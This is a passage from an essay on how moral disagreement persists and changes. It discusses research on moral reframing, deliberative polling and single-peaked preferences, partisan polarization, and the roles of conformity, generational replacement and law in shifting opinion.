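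Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people mainly disagree about which justifications matter most, so moral disputes would largely be about how much weight each one deserves. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. An atheist can tick "God would approve" as a reason her opponents might give, even if she thinks it counts for nothing. She and her opponents would then also disagree about which considerations count at all.

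People can also agree that harm matters but disagree about who gets hurt. In *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) propose that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. And people may not mean the arguments they give. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes research by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people often talk about harm strategically in debates over abortion, sex work and women's clothing. Insincere arguments can still persuade, so this doesn't refute Strimling's theory, but it means we can't learn what people value just by listening to them argue.

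### What happens when people hear an argument

In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a test of whether moral arguments change what people think and do. They randomly assigned 1,332 philosophy students, by discussion section, to study either charitable giving or the ethics of eating meat. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charitable giving.

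The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among those who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. Some students had also watched a video in favor of vegetarianism, so the effect might have come from the images. In a later study of 730 students, agreement rose from 37 to 54 percent after the class, and students who watched footage of factory farms changed their opinions no more than those who didn't.

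This is strong evidence that arguments can change moral verdicts and even behavior, at least among students and for a few weeks, but it isn't evidence that they bring people together. If the share of students who agree with a claim rises from 29 to 43 percent, the chance that two random students disagree about it rises from 41 to 49 percent.

The students heard an argument about suffering, which most people already care about. Persuading someone with different priorities may require a different argument. Feinberg and Willer (2015) suggested that people usually argue from their own values and would do better to argue from their listeners'. When the researchers asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to values such as loyalty. Conservatives were no better at appealing to liberals. But conservatives supported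 same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals supported military spending more after reading that the army helps poor people get ahead.

This technique, called moral reframing, works like Ana's appeal to Marek's loyalty. It can bring people to the same verdict without changing anyone's weights. Later results have been less consistent, and even before that, in 2014, Martin Day and colleagues had found that appeals to conservative values could make conservatives more liberal on some issues, but that appeals to liberal values didn't make liberals more conservative. Moral arguments also strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, so a message that wins over some opponents may make its supporters less willing to compromise.

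Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested arguments on nine issues with 375 people. The Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, reports that arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments that were more conservative mostly persuaded conservatives. This result supports a central assumption of moral argument theory. It also suggests that liberals have more arguments available for persuading conservatives than conservatives have for persuading liberals.

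Reframing has limits, because some arguments don't fit some positions. "You can stretch it a bit but not that much," Strimling told the magazine Nautilus.

In some settings, arguments alone don't seem to change people's attitudes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2020 that canvassers who gave voters arguments for including unauthorized immigrants had no measurable effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes shifted slightly and stayed that way for at least four months. This fits the Prindle Institute's point about trust and the idea that people adjust their weights after coming to care about someone.

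### Agreeing about what the dispute is

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, without a canvasser trying to win them over. Organizers ask for their opinions before and after. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) used data from several such polls to test whether discussion brought people's rankings of the options closer to fitting a single shared dimension, even if the rankings didn't become more alike.

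Suppose three students have to choose a menu for their canteen.

| Student | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | Meat every day | One meatless day | No meat |
| Lena | One meatless day | No meat | Meat every day |
| Omar | No meat | Meat every day | One meatless day |

If they vote on two menus at a time, the results go in a circle, as Ana's three concerns did. Meat every day beats one meatless day, which beats no meat, which beats meat every day.

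The circle depends on Omar, who thinks a single meatless day is an empty gesture. Suppose that in discussion he comes to see the question as how much meat the canteen should serve. He still ranks no meat first, but now ranks one meatless day second. One meatless day then beats both other menus, although no student's favorite has changed.

Rankings like these are called single-peaked, which means we can arrange the options in a line, here from most meat to least, so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favorite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and everyone's rankings are single-peaked along the same line, majority votes between pairs of options can't produce a circle.

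List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share generally rose after deliberation, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learned the most. Agreement about the best option generally didn't rise. Discussion can therefore help people reach a decision while they still disagree about what is right. But a shared line isn't always an improvement, since it may leave out something important. If Omar also cares whether the canteen's workers keep their jobs, a line from more meat to less can't represent that concern.

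### Differences that remain

People may accept the same moral considerations but weigh them differently. Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, measured these differences by making people choose between values. In their first study, 75 students in Britain made 160 quick choices between short phrases, deciding, for example, whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. On average, they picked the phrase about care 70 percent of the time it appeared, compared with 39 percent for purity and 37 percent for authority.

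In a later study, these choices helped to predict people's political orientation even after the researchers accounted for their answers to the usual moral foundations questionnaire. This is good evidence that people who disagree about politics weigh moral concerns differently, as well as disagreeing about facts. It doesn't show that the weights are permanent, or that they come before political views. In 2019 Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith reported that people's political views predicted later changes in their moral foundations better than their foundations predicted changes in their politics.

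American parties have moved apart. The Pew Research Center asked the same ten questions about political values between 1994 and 2017, and the average gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from 15 to 36 points. In 2025, Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats supported same-sex marriage, compared with 41 percent of Republicans, down from 55 percent in 2022. That was the widest gap between the parties Gallup had recorded. Moral argument theory can explain why liberals change their views first, but it can't easily explain why conservatives would reverse theirs when the arguments hadn't changed.

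The gap between parties can grow without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two parties each have 100 members, and half of each party supports some policy. If 20 supporters leave the first party for the second and 20 opponents move the other way, support falls to 30 percent in the first and rises to 70 percent in the second, but remains 50 percent overall.

People also tend to exaggerate these divisions. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) cite surveys in which Americans overestimated how many of their opponents held extreme views and underestimated how much the parties had in common. Someone who thinks her opponents share none of her values has little reason to look for an argument that would appeal to them.

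### Agreement without argument

People may adopt the views of those around them to fit in. Conformity can spread a view quickly, but it favors whatever view is already common, so it can't explain why the same opinions have gained ground in so many countries. It may also matter less for moral questions than for others. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe research in which people who saw an issue as moral were better at resisting group pressure. But they were also better at resisting arguments, which makes debate less likely to settle such issues.

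A society's opinions can also change because older people die and younger people replace them. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most adults have fairly settled attitudes makes this plausible. For same-sex marriage, however, the sociologist Dawn Baunach estimated that only about a third of the change in American attitudes between 1988 and 2006 came from generational replacement, and the rest from people changing their minds. Even the generational part could be due to argument, if people are most open to it when young.

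Laws may change opinion too, since people often take them as a sign of what others accept. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes hadn't changed. This is evidence against an immediate effect on moral judgments, though the law could still change them slowly as married gay couples become a familiar part of people's lives.

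Material conditions can change behavior before anyone has won an argument. Strimling and colleagues mention that unmarried couples began living together in Stockholm in the mid-1800s, when most Swedes found it scandalous, and that historians have attributed this to the rising cost of getting married. Once enough couples were doing it, their neighbors could see whether anyone was worse off. Couples too poor to afford a wedding may have done more than any philosopher to weaken the case against living together, partly by giving other people a better argument for it.
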